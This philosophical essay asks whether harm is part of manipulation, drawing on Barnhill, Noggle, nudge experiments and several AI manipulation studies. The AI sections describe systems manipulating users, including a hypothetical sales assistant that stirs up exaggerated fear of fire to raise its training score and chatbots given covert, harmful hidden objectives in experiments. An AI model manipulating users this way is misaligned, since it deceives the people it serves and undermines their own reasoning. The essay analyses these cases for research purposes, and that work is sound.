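# Is Harm Part of Manipulation? Beneficial Manipulation and Harmful Honest Persuasion

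## What it means to define manipulation by harm

Manipulation is influence on what a person believes, feels or chooses that is neither coercion nor honest reasoning. Philosophers disagree about what else defines it. On some definitions, a person manipulates someone only if he leaves her worse off, and some tests of AI systems treat a bad outcome as the sign of manipulation. Beneficial manipulation and harmful honest persuasion both count against defining manipulation by harm.

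A woman has found a lump and refuses to see a doctor. A friend tells her, falsely, that her employer now requires a check-up. She goes, and the doctor finds a cancer early enough to cure it. In a second case, a financial adviser recommends a fund to a client. He explains the risks accurately, discloses his fee and answers all her questions truthfully. She invests, the market falls, and she loses a fifth of her savings.

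Most people would probably say that the friend manipulated someone, even though he saved a life, and that the adviser did not, even though his client lost money. If they are right, harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation.

### Between coercion and honest persuasion

The target is the person whose beliefs, feelings or choices someone tries to influence. Coercion restricts the target's options. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) adopts the philosopher Allen Wood's account, in which coercing someone means leaving her only one acceptable choice. A robber's threat works because the victim reasons correctly that she should hand over her wallet.

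Honest persuasion works through the target's reasoning without changing their options. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes it as offering relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, which the target can examine and reject. True statements can still mislead. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep another person off a plane tells her about recent plane crashes. The crashes all happened, but they give her a false impression of danger. Honest persuasion therefore requires accurate information and sound reasons, presented so as not to mislead.

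Some influence is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, but probably not all of it is manipulation. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking may tell a smoker nothing new, and dressing up for a job interview gives the employer little evidence of what the applicant is usually like. Neither is coercion or rational persuasion, and neither looks much like manipulation. Robert Noggle uses both examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) to show that a definition of manipulation must do more than rule out coercion and rational persuasion.

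In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) use the term "demarcation problem" for the search for a feature that distinguishes manipulation from other influence. Harm looks promising because Shakespeare's Iago, the stock example of a manipulator, ruins Othello, while the well-dressed job applicant harms nobody. Harm would also explain why the word "manipulation" usually carries blame.

### Two questions, and how one case can settle them

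Noggle distinguishes two questions that a theory of manipulation should answer. The identification question is which influences are manipulative, and the evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong. Harm could be part of the answer to either, and much confusion comes from mixing the two up. For example, someone who says "but it did her good" may mean that the friend did not manipulate the woman with the lump, or that he did and was right to.

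The two answers constrain each other. If every influence other than coercion and rational persuasion is manipulation, and manipulation is wrong whatever the stakes, then the job applicant acts wrongly by putting on a suit. Hardly anyone would accept that, so we must reject at least one of the two claims.

Wood objects to defining manipulation as wrongful influence because moral argument needs words that pick out facts, which can then serve as reasons for blame. Jongepier and Klenk give the example of someone who wonders what is wrong with social media. The reply "it can be manipulative" is informative, but it would lose much of its force if "manipulative" already meant "wrong". *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) sets out a taxonomy of emotional manipulation by chatbots. People applying the taxonomy first decide whether an influence is manipulation and only then whether it is right or wrong.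 They consider benefit to the chatbot's user at the second stage.

Philosophers usually try to answer the identification question with necessary and sufficient conditions. A necessary condition is one that something must meet to qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) gives the example of water and oxygen, which are necessary for human life. A sufficient condition is enough by itself for something to qualify. Water and oxygen are not sufficient for human life, since a tank can contain both without containing a person. By the traditional definition, being born within the sound of London's Bow Bells is both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney.

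The claim that harm is necessary for manipulation fails if even one case of manipulation does the target no harm, and the friend's lie may be such a case. The claim that harm is sufficient fails if even one influence harms its target without being manipulation, as the adviser's recommendation may.

This procedure relies on intuitions about cases, and Jongepier and Klenk warn that the intuitions in the literature may be those of philosophers from a few rich Western societies. They also leave open whether manipulation has strict conditions at all. Instances of manipulation may resemble clear examples such as Iago's without all sharing any one feature. Harm could then be typical of manipulation without being necessary, and the friend's lie would not disprove that. But a typical feature is a poor basis for a rule, because anyone who refuses to call an influence manipulation until someone finds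 harm is treating harm as necessary.

### What counts as harm

The usual definition of harm is comparative. As Bowen (2022) states it in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, an event harms a person if and only if she is worse off, all things considered, than she would have been had the event not occurred. For influence, this means comparing how the target's life went with how it would have gone without the influence.

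Comparing an outcome with what would otherwise have happened is different from comparing before with after. Suppose the adviser's client started with $100,000 and now has $80,000, a drop of $20,000. If she would otherwise have left the money in a savings account and ended with $102,000, the advice cost her $22,000. If she would otherwise have followed her brother's tip and ended with $40,000, the advice left her $40,000 better off.

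A harm criterion (any rule that makes harm to the target necessary, sufficient or both for manipulation) needs a view about what would have happened otherwise. This is difficult for AI systems. Carroll and colleagues point out that people change even when nobody manipulates them, and often for the better, as when a news feed keeps a reader informed. The reader's earlier self is therefore a bad baseline. But if the baseline is the reader without that feed, it is unclear whether she would have had a random feed, a competitor's, or none.

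The comparative definition also has trouble with cases where someone else would have caused the same loss. For example, if a con man gets a woman's savings by lying to her an hour before a rival would have taken them, she is no worse off than she would have been without the lie. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, argues that such cases are not obviously fatal to the comparative account, because overall harm differs from harm in one respect. This distinction may save the account of harm, but if manipulation requires *overall* harm, the first con man still did not manipulate her.

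This definition of harm is morally neutral, which suits it well to the identification question. A falling tree can harm someone, and so can a person who justifiably defends himself, so a definition of manipulation that mentions harm in this sense does not assume that manipulation is wrong. The definition of harm also leaves open what makes someone "worse off", whether frustrated desires, lost health or something else. The harm in question is outcome harm, which comes from what the target believes or does because of the influence. Whether the method of influence is itself a harm (process harm) is a separate dispute.

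Luck can also make an act's actual harm differ from its expected harm, meaning the possible harms weighted by their probabilities. Bowen imagines a woman who plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate. The chamber is empty and the housemate never finds out, so the act does no harm even though its expected harm was severe.

If manipulation requires actual harm, whether someone has manipulated another person can depend on luck. Suppose a swindler lies to sell someone $10,000 of mining shares that have a 95 percent chance of becoming worthless and a 5 percent chance of earning her $50,000. Her expected loss is $7,000. If the company then strikes lithium and she makes the $50,000, the swindler did not manipulate her, and nobody could have known this until the drilling results came in. The friend's lie raises the same problem in reverse. It was a good bet for the woman, but if the lump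 had turned out to be harmless, she would have lost an afternoon and some sleep, and the lie would have done slight harm.

Expected harm is therefore the more sensible choice for a definition, though it raises the question of whose information determines the probabilities. The two readings would differ less if a risk were itself a harm. Bowen thinks it never is, or only in a small range of cases, but agrees that imposing a risk matters morally. Stefánsson defends the opposite view in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*. He takes the probability to be the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who knows all the relevant facts, and harm to be a setback to a legitimate interest, such as an interest in safety. On that view, the swindler's customer suffered a harm even though she got rich.

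A last distinction is between harm to the target and harm to other people. In a case that Hanna takes from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman has bought golf clubs for Robin, and the Joker talks Batman into keeping them. Batman, the target, gains a set of clubs, and Robin loses out. In Noggle's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by contrast, an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she hid a bomb, which wrecks her plans but saves many other people. Harm to others matters a great deal to whether an influence is justified, but the harm criterion concerns only effects on the target.

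### Four versions of the harm criterion

People who connect manipulation with harm may mean any of four things.

- Harm is necessary. No influence is manipulation unless it leaves the target worse off, so the friend did not manipulate.
- Harm is sufficient. Any influence that leaves the target worse off is manipulation, so the adviser did.
- Harm is one condition beside a method. Manipulation is influence by certain means, such as deception or playing on a weakness, that also harms the target.
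- Harm only explains why manipulation is wrong. It has no place in the definition.

The claim that harm is sufficient for manipulation is hard to defend when stated so plainly. Coercion usually leaves people worse off too, and Jongepier and Klenk observe more generally that people can reach the same bad end state by many routes, not all of them manipulative. It is easier to adopt the claim by accident, as an evaluator does by recording only how people fared after talking to a chatbot and classifying the bad results as manipulation.

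A definition that requires a particular method as well as harm no longer counts the honest adviser as a manipulator. Serious definitions that include harm most often take this form. Anne Barnhill's, for example, has a clause about effects that are typically or likely against the target's self-interest. The European Union's AI Act is similar. As Akbulut and colleagues report, it prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they "cause or are likely to cause" significant harm. But the combined definition still makes harm necessary, so the friend's lie is as much a counterexample to it as to the simpler claim.

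The explanatory version answers the evaluation question, so a counterexample to it must concern whether an act is wrong, not whether it counts as manipulation. If manipulation were wrong only because it harmed the target, manipulation that helped her could not be even pro tanto wrong (wrong in one respect that stronger reasons might outweigh). Noggle reports few if any defenders of this claim. In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) allows that nudges, which steer people's choices without coercion, may be undesirable on balance if they manipulate, even when they benefit people. The more modest claim that harm, when it occurs, makes a manipulative act worse is hard to dispute.

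*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives welfare a subtler role. It presents a welfarist objection to manipulation, one based on how well people's lives go. Manipulators replace a person's choices with their own, though she probably knows her situation better than they do. This objection concerns what manipulation tends to do, so one case that turns out well does not refute it.

Crossing the method with the result gives four kinds of case.

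| | Target better off | Target worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative method | Beneficial manipulation (the friend's lie). Tests whether harm is necessary, alone or beside a method, and whether harm alone explains the wrong. | Ordinary harmful manipulation (Iago and Othello). All four versions can accept it. |
| Honest method | Ordinary good advice. All four versions can accept it. | Harmful honest persuasion (the adviser's recommendation). Tests whether harm is sufficient. |

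If harm is part of the definition, nobody can label the friend's method in the upper row manipulative before checking the result, and a critic who does so has assumed the conclusion. A fair test holds the method fixed and varies the outcome. In a second version of the story, the friend tells exactly the same lie, but the lump is harmless and a car hits the woman outside the clinic. On the actual-harm reading, he manipulated her in this version but not in the original, although he said the same words for the same reason. A defender of the criterion can accept this and say that he merely lied to her in the original, but then has to explain why the same lie counts as manipulation only when it leads to harm.

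The columns also depend on how harm is understood. The adviser's client ended up worse off, but if the fund was a sensible choice when she bought it, she suffered no expected harm, and on that reading her case no longer belongs in the lower right-hand cell. Testing whether *expected* harm is sufficient for manipulation requires a less comfortable example, in which someone honestly presents accurate information and sound reasons to a person who will predictably end up worse off because of them.

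## Definitions that include harm or self-interest

A definition can refer to the target's interests without depending on how things turn out for her. The philosopher Anne Barnhill's 2014 chapter *What Is Manipulation?* gives a definition of this kind, probably the most careful version of the harm criterion. AI researchers have also considered including harm in their definitions, but several recent definitions leave it out.

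### Barnhill's self-interest clause

Barnhill built on Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), which compares a manipulator to someone adjusting the "psychological levers" of belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. According to Noggle, a person acts manipulatively if he tries to move someone's levers away from the settings he thinks are ideal for her.

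People can fall short of an ideal in ways that benefit them, which creates a difficulty for Noggle's account. Barnhill imagines a president whose adviser believes that re-election would be good for him but worries that he isn't motivated enough. The president went to Yale and feels intense malice towards Princeton graduates, so she reminds him that his opponent is one. Spite over where someone went to university is not a fitting emotion, so Noggle's account seems to make the adviser a manipulator. According to *Manipulation and Influence*, a thesis defending a version of Noggle's account, Barnhill thinks she is not one.

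Appeals to selfishness raise the same problem. Suppose a woman has inherited a house and feels she ought to let her unemployed brother live there. A friend keeps talking about the holidays she could have if she sold it, until she hardly thinks about her brother, and she sells. The friend knew that she would end up caring too much about money and too little about her brother, so by Noggle's test the friend acted manipulatively. But it seems more accurate to say that the friend tempted her. Manipulation usually has a victim, and the victim here, if there is one, is the brother rather than the woman.

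Barnhill therefore added a condition about self-interest. She defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that the person falls short of the ideals for them in ways that are "typically" against the person's interests or "likely" to be in the situation at hand (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, "directly" means by saying or doing something. Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt, so a man who tries and fails to make his wife feel guilty over nothing has acted manipulatively, whereas Barnhill's definition requires that the wife end up with a misplaced emotion, a false belief or some other fault. Barnhill takes no position on whether the influence must be intentional. She also thinks that people use "manipulation" inconsistently, sometimes judging the influence by the influencer's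 own ideals and sometimes by an objective standard.

Under the self-interest clause, the awkward cases no longer seem to count as manipulation. The adviser's reminder helps the president to win, and selling the house makes the woman richer (provided that the money outweighs any loss of her brother's affection). The clause also doesn't make harm sufficient for manipulation. The honest financial adviser's client lost a fifth of her savings, but he did not manipulate her, because he gave her true beliefs and reasonable hopes.

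The words "typically" and "likely" set two different tests, and an influence needs to meet only one of them. "Likely" concerns the expected harm in the particular situation. By that test, the swindler whose mining shares had a 95 percent chance of becoming worthless manipulated his customer, even though she happened to get rich. "Typically" concerns the kind of influence. False beliefs about what an employer requires usually do people no good, so the friend who lied to the woman with the lump may have manipulated her even though his lie was likely to help. Barnhill accepts that people can be manipulated for their own good, which the word "typically" allows.

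It also makes the answer depend on how we describe the kind of influence. A false belief about work is typically bad for people, but a false belief that sends a sick person to a doctor is typically good for them. The president's case has the same problem, because malice towards strangers probably does most people more harm than good. If that is the right description of what the adviser stirred up, she is a manipulator after all.

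Some later writers drop these two words. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes Barnhill as requiring that manipulation "must hurt" the target's self-interest, and *Manipulation and Influence* describes the proposal in similar terms. Both versions are stronger than what Barnhill wrote. Her definition allows beneficial manipulation, which would be impossible if manipulation had to hurt its target.

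In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), Robert Goodin proposes an older test based on the target's will instead of her interests. He asks whether an influence is deceptive and whether it is contrary to her putative will, which is roughly what she would want. His test and Barnhill's can give different results when someone wants what is bad for her. If a man deceives his wife into giving up cigarettes when she wants to go on smoking, he acts against her will but probably in her interest. He is a manipulator by Goodin's test but may not be by Barnhill's, depending on whether that kind of deception is typically bad for people.

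### Objections to the clause

*Manipulation and Influence* changes the president's case so that the opponent did not go to Princeton and the adviser lies about it. The belief is still in the president's interest, and he might thank her later, but the thesis concludes that she manipulated him.

Both versions have the same benefit and differ only in method, so if the lie is manipulation and the reminder is not, the benefit cannot be what excuses the reminder. A more likely explanation is that the reminder was true. Barnhill could reply that false beliefs typically harm people and a little rivalry typically does not, but then the verdict would not depend on this president's own interests.

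The thesis also tries to explain the original case without the clause. The adviser may find such rivalry childish in herself but acceptable in him, in which case she isn't pushing him away from what she considers ideal for him. This is less convincing, because we can add that she finds it childish in him too. Even then, her reminder looks more like a pep talk than manipulation, so Barnhill identified a real problem for Noggle.

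Part of the dispute is about the purpose of good reasoning. *Manipulation and Influence* holds that people reason well when they decide rationally in light of whatever goals they have. It rejects the view that the purpose of good reasoning is to promote the reasoner's own interests. On that view, spite that helps the president win may be the ideal response for him in the circumstances.

That matters because many people's goals are not selfish. Suppose a woman plans to give $5,000 to a charity, and a man who dislikes the charity tells her, falsely, that its director has been stealing. She keeps her money. He has defeated her goal by deceiving her, which looks like a clear case of manipulation, but she is $5,000 better off. The word "typically" doesn't help much, since false beliefs that discourage people from giving money away typically leave them richer. A defender of the clause could say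 that achieving her goals, whatever they are, is in her interest. But on that view, the woman who sold the house may also have acted against her interest, if helping her brother was one of her goals.

Klenk offers a different counterexample to the view that manipulation requires a bad outcome. A politician who cares nothing about the environment gives voters good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. Klenk considers this manipulation even though the result may suit the voters well. The example is weaker than the adviser's lie, because the voters received sound reasons and many people would call the politician insincere rather than manipulative.

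### Benefit to the system

AI researchers came to the question with a practical aim, which was to detect manipulation by systems that nobody had designed to manipulate. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, a DeepMind paper from the period of GPT-3, proposed a definition for systems that act only by producing text. Such a system manipulates a person if she responds to its output in a way that benefits the system, and does so for at least one of these reasons:

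- The system bypassed her rational deliberation.
- She came to have a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or a misplaced emotion.
- The system put her under pressure by attaching a cost to refusal, for example by threatening to stop talking to her.

The idea of a faulty mental state comes from Noggle and Barnhill. Barnhill also requires a connection with the target's interests. Kenton and colleagues mention this clause but instead require that the system benefit, meaning that the person's response improves the system's score on its training objective. They include this condition to separate manipulation that the objective encourages from mere error.

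Suppose training rewards a shopping assistant for sales. It frightens a man with an exaggerated story about house fires, and he buys a smoke alarm that later saves his life. On this definition the assistant manipulated him, even though he is much better off, because his fear was out of proportion and the sale raised the assistant's score. Now suppose a medical chatbot, with no reward at stake, wrongly tells a woman that her rash is nothing serious, and she puts off treatment. She is worse off, but the chatbot made an error and did not manipulate her.

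Kenton and colleagues concede that their definition of manipulation is broad. It covers graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, and it may cover jokes and novels, which play on people's emotions or briefly mislead them. They accept this because, for safety reasons, they would rather know about such behaviour "even if it may benefit the human". They count white lies as deception for similar reasons. Their definition of manipulation also leaves open whether manipulation is always wrong.

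This is a reasonable choice for a monitoring tool. Extra flags are a nuisance, but developers can review the flagged cases and dismiss the harmless ones. If the monitor flagged only harmful cases, its developers would need to know in advance what was good for each user.

### Harm as one of four axes

In 2023, Carroll and colleagues arranged the possible definitions of manipulation along four axes, without settling on one definition: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Incentives are present if influencing people increases the system's reward in training. Intent is present if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.

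They think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, but they do not say the same about harm. They write that a main goal of studying AI manipulation is to prevent "harmful manipulation", a phrase that would be redundant if all manipulation were harmful.

They also describe the definition by Kenton and colleagues as based on "specific notions of harm", namely bypassed deliberation, faulty mental states and repercussions for refusing. This is puzzling because the definition deliberately includes beneficial cases. The description makes sense only if bypassing someone's deliberation is itself a harm, even when the outcome doesn't harm them, as with the man and the smoke alarm.

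A definition of manipulation that includes harmful outcomes needs a baseline to measure harm against, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can choose one neutrally. One approach is to estimate "natural shifts", or how people's preferences would change without the recommender system that selects their posts. But researchers would still have to decide what people would have seen instead.

The choice of comparison can reverse the result. Suppose a reader's hostility to a rival political party rises from 50 to 60 on a 100-point scale over a year with a news feed. She is 10 points more hostile than when she started. If a feed with the newest posts first would have brought her to 58, the actual feed left her 2 points more hostile than that feed would have. If a competitor's feed would have brought her to 66, the actual feed left her 6 points less hostile than the competitor's would have.

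Even an agreed baseline would not settle whether hostility is bad for her. Carroll and colleagues point out that natural shifts might themselves make users more polarised, or move them left or right. A designer who treats those shifts as the standard has in effect decided that they are acceptable. Another method is to list the "delicate" parts of a person's mind, such as her beliefs and moods, that the system should have no incentive to change. Choosing what goes on the list is also a value judgement, though it may look like a technical setting.

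Some researchers avoid these judgements by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not. Carroll and colleagues consider this definition too broad. For example, a system that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn faster has an incentive to change what the pupils believe, and it would be useless without that incentive. People can also ask a system to influence them in this way.

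They suggest that companies could ask users directly. Facebook, for example, could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. The judgement would then depend on users' own wishes, though a platform that profits from their time has a conflict of interest. A user may also approve of a change in her tastes only because the system has already changed them.

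### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Recent definitions mostly follow Kenton and colleagues in not requiring harm to the target, and some don't require benefit to the system either. In philosophy, Massimo Renzo's 2025 account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, in order to make her fall short. She can fall short by failing to do what she has reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. The second possibility covers the woman with the lump, who had an excellent reason to see a doctor but went because of a rule that did not exist.

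In AI research, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. The definition applies whether the objective is good or bad for the user, so a chatbot with secret instructions to get people to see their dentist would manipulate them if it steered them covertly.

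Researchers can limit a study to harmful manipulation by what they choose to test. Smith and colleagues had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some participants saw explanations of the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives, and their beliefs moved 78 percent less towards its objective than the beliefs of those who saw no explanations. Because every participant faced a harmful objective, we cannot tell from this result whether the same explanations would make people resist a chatbot that was secretly trying to help them.

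*The Hidden Puppet Master* likewise assesses benefit only in the second stage of its taxonomy, after classifying an influence as manipulation or not. The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues has "harmful manipulation" in its title, which suggests that not all manipulation is harmful. By contrast, the EU's AI Act bans manipulation only if it causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

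### The attractions of a harm clause

A harm clause is still attractive because it explains why "manipulation" is a criticism, excludes trivial influence, and gives testers something to measure.

Defining manipulation as influence that leaves people worse off, or tends to, explains why people dislike being told they have manipulated someone. It does so without defining manipulation as wrong, so it meets Wood's demand that the word describe facts. But people often resent manipulation before they know whether it harmed them. A woman who discovers that her husband faked a panic attack to keep her from a party will probably be angry even if she hears that the party was dreadful.

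The case for excluding trivial influence is stronger. It would be odd to call someone a manipulator for dressing up for a date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers calling this harmless manipulation, but objects that we would then need to know what distinguishes it from other manipulation. A harm clause would answer that. Smith and colleagues' definition would benefit from one, since a tutoring chatbot that quietly tries to build a pupil's confidence is also steering her towards a hidden objective.

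But whether an influence is harmful is a poor guide to whether it is trivial. A guilt trip over the washing-up is still manipulative, even if the job takes its target ten minutes and she feels better for having a clean kitchen. And wearing a well-chosen suit can lead to a miserable marriage. Barnhill's clause excludes the suit, because dressing up typically does the other person no harm, but a rule based on actual harm would not.

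Harm appeals to people who test AI systems mainly because they can measure it, by counting lost money and wasted hours. Other criteria are harder to measure. Kenton and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as bypassing deliberation, and Carroll and colleagues find no agreed way to measure a system's intent. Asking people whether a system secretly influenced them may prompt them to say that it did. In an experiment, a control group that talks to a neutral chatbot can also provide a baseline, which is hard to find for a news feed, though someone still has to decide what "neutral" means.

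Smith and colleagues stress, however, that experiments testing whether a chatbot manipulates people must avoid doing participants lasting harm, so they measure changes in belief instead. A good doctor's accurate argument also changes beliefs, so this measurement shows how much a chatbot influenced people, but not whether it manipulated them or left them worse off.

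## Hidden nudges towards health and safety

In 2016, researchers moved the fruit at a Dutch hospital's takeaway counter from the back of the stall to a spot beside the till. The stall sold 156 pieces that week, up from 90 in an ordinary week, as Cheung, Gillebaart and colleagues (2019) report in *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away*. Nobody told the customers why the fruit had moved. If the researchers manipulated those customers and did them good, manipulation does not require harm.

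Moving the fruit was a nudge, a change in how someone presents options that steers choice without removing any option or changing its price much. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the idea as a way of helping people to choose better. The argument from nudges runs as follows:

1. Some hidden nudges are manipulation.
2. Some of these nudges leave their targets better off.
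3. So manipulation need not harm its target.

A nudge is a counterexample only if that same nudge is both manipulative and helpful.

In a footnote to *For Your Own Good*, the philosopher Judith Lichtenberg (2016) briefly argues that manipulation doesn't essentially involve harm, unless we define nudging as harmful in itself. Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for her own good, and when it succeeds, it prevents her from harming herself. The argument is incomplete because it assumes, without showing, that some successful paternalism is manipulation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) does classify a supermarket's placing fruit and vegetables at eye level as manipulation with "beneficial intentions". But good intentions aren't enough for the argument, since the shopper has to end up better off.

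### Whether hidden nudges manipulate

Placing fruit at eye level is a weak example of manipulation. The customer can see where the fruit is and believes nothing false about it, and convenience is a real, if small, reason to buy something. She may not know that the manager expected the display to change what she buys, but shopkeepers arrange most of their goods with that in mind, and few people would say a shop manipulated them by putting umbrellas near the door on a wet day.

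A surgeon's choice of words is a better example. Suppose a woman will probably die within two years unless she has an operation that kills one patient in ten. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 percent survive than if they hear that 10 percent die. The surgeon knows this and tells her only that 90 percent survive. She agrees to the operation, though she would have refused if he had said that 10 percent die.

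Both descriptions give the same risk, so his choice between them gave her no reason to agree. It looks like manipulation because it changed her decision anyway, and she would probably be embarrassed to cite it as her reason. But the surgeon told her the truth, and she could have worked out the death rate by subtraction. If talk of death makes patients fear a 10 percent risk more than they should, a patient who hears about survival instead may see her situation more accurately. By Noggle's test, a surgeon who believes this does not act manipulatively, because he is moving her fear towards the level he considers ideal.

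Defenders of nudges also reply, more generally, that some framing is unavoidable. The surgeon has to describe the risk somehow, and even if he gives both figures, one has to come first. Lichtenberg discusses Carolyn, a character of Thaler and Sunstein's who runs a cafeteria and has to put the food in some order. Carolyn could arrange it for health, for profit or at random, and each arrangement would affect what people eat. She could also try to copy what the customers would choose on their own, but that assumes they have preferences that don't depend on the arrangement. If she must influence people anyway, it seems odd to call her a manipulator for choosing a good influence.

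The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with an example. Jones is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview and cannot avoid bumping into other passengers. He takes advantage of this to bump a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse Jones for deliberately pushing his rival off the train.

The harm to the rival gives the example some of its force, so suppose instead that Jones bumps a stranger off a train that he knows is about to crash. He has done her an enormous favour, but he has still shoved her on purpose. The crowd makes no difference to what he did in either version. Similarly, the fact that every description has some influence shows that a patient cannot reasonably demand a description with no influence, but it does not show that the surgeon's deliberate choice was innocent.

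Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, whom Lichtenberg discusses, think intention makes the difference because deliberately shaping someone's choices imposes one's will on them. Lichtenberg questions whether nudging imposes anyone's will. Someone in a cafeteria queue may want both cake and a long, healthy life, so a nudge towards salad serves one of her own desires. This is a good reply in Carolyn's case. It works less well for the surgeon, whose patient also wants to live but has not yet decided whether the operation is worth the risk.

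Another way to separate manipulative nudges from harmless ones is to ask how easily the target could resist. The philosopher Yashar Saghai proposed a test of this kind in 2013. Roughly, a person can easily resist an influence if she can notice it and hold back the impulse it produces, and nothing about her circumstances makes either hard. Placing fruit by the till easily passes this test. The surgeon's wording may not, because the patient is frightened and unlikely to notice how it affects her.

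But an influence can be easy to resist and still be manipulative, as a clumsy guilt trip is. Conversely, graphic warnings about smoking, which the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby discussed in 2012, can be hard to put out of one's mind but aren't obviously manipulative. This is probably because the pictures only make smokers as frightened of lung cancer as they should be. Saghai's test is therefore more useful for measuring how much control an influence exerts than for identifying manipulation.

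A more common approach distinguishes nudges that inform people from nudges that exploit a bias. A calorie label informs, while the surgeon exploits the fact that people react differently to equivalent numbers. Some philosophers define all nudges as devices that exploit biases or mental shortcuts. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* quotes several such definitions and remarks that they already sound like criticism. By these definitions, a plain calorie label is not a nudge, and the claim that nudges manipulate is much easier to believe.

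Lichtenberg argues that informing and nudging can almost never be separated in practice. Her best example is a true story that the lawyer William Simon told in 1991. Simon was defending a housekeeper, Mrs Jones, who was accused of leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident. He explained the advantages of a plea deal, then the disadvantages, and ended by saying that accepting it "wouldn't be total justice". Mrs Jones was ready to refuse, but she took the deal after a more experienced colleague went over the same considerations in a different order, described the small chance of prison in slightly more detail and left out the remark about justice.

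Neither lawyer lied, and Simon was trying hard not to influence her. The story shows that we can't tell informing from nudging by checking whether the facts are correct, though the two may still differ. A lawyer may put the risk of prison last because it matters most and he wants his client to remember it, or because he has noticed that she agrees to whatever she heard last. He is exploiting a weakness only in the second case, though a transcript might not reveal it. Philosophers have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative, but the surgeon who deliberately uses a known bias is more plausibly manipulative than Carolyn or Simon.

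### Whether nudges still work in the open

The argument concerns *hidden* nudges, and many people think these are manipulative because they are hidden. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that nudges "typically work best in the dark". A British House of Lords committee treated how covert a nudge is as a main test of whether it is defensible. The committee preferred direct disclosure in principle, but in 2011 it settled for nudges that a perceptive person could spot, partly because telling people about the nudges might make them less effective.

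Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You are about to be nudged*, tested this with defaults, the options that take effect if a person does nothing. They asked alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the *New York Times* to fill in hypothetical instructions for their end-of-life medical care. The researchers had already ticked the answers that favoured comfort on some forms and those that favoured prolonging life on others. Some participants learned about the defaults before they started, and the rest only after they finished. Everyone then filled in the form again with nothing ticked.

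The form covered five treatments, including resuscitation and feeding tubes. Among people who did not know about the defaults, an average of 46.9 percent chose comfort when it was the default and 30.2 percent when it was not, a gap of about 17 percentage points. Among people warned in advance, the gap was about 10 points, though when each treatment was analyzed separately, it was statistically significant only for dialysis. People who learned about the defaults afterwards still showed a gap of 11 points on the blank form.

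This remaining influence is odd. Participants knew that other people had received the opposite default, so they had no reason to treat theirs as advice. Laziness doesn't explain much either, at least on the blank form, where they had to enter an answer whatever they chose. Some may have been happy with their first answers, but the default had helped produce those answers.

Later experiments mostly show that disclosure does not weaken nudges. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 23 publications, covering 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than hidden ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. Two methods of correcting for publication bias removed this advantage, and a third increased it. In studies that also had a group with no nudge, disclosure made no significant difference. Defaults account for 88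 percent of the results, and only two come from outside a laboratory or an online study.

When the researchers at the Dutch takeaway put the fruit by the till again and added a sign, the stall sold 164 pieces. But the sign read "We help you make healthy choices", so customers could not learn from it that the researchers had moved the fruit or that the move was meant to affect them.

Many other disclosures may be just as uninformative. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews several experiments in which about half of the participants or fewer could answer simple questions about the message they had just seen. Other participants noticed nudges that the researchers meant to hide. In one experiment, 71 percent of students spotted a default without help. These findings may explain why hidden and disclosed nudges have similar effects. Michaelsen found one experiment with a default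 and real money in which disclosure clearly reduced the effect, lowering the share of participants who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62 to 50 percent.

Even perfect evidence on disclosure would not settle whether hidden nudges manipulate. If a con man finds out that his victim would have given him the money had he asked honestly, he has still conned her. But the experiments do undermine the excuse that a helpful nudge has to be secret to work.

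### Whether people feel manipulated

If ordinary people called helpful nudges manipulative, that would support the argument, since both sides rely on ordinary judgments about cases, but the evidence that they do is indirect. Medical Xpress (2023) describes a 2018 study in which people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States gave examples of psychological manipulation. About 45 percent of the examples were from marketing and advertising, 19 percent were from research, such as the use of placebos, and 7 percent were from political campaigning. People typically described methods that subtly change moods and thoughts, so that someone does things without having consciously consented. This describes how manipulation works and doesn't mention a bad result. Placebos would also be a surprising example if people thought manipulation had to be harmful.

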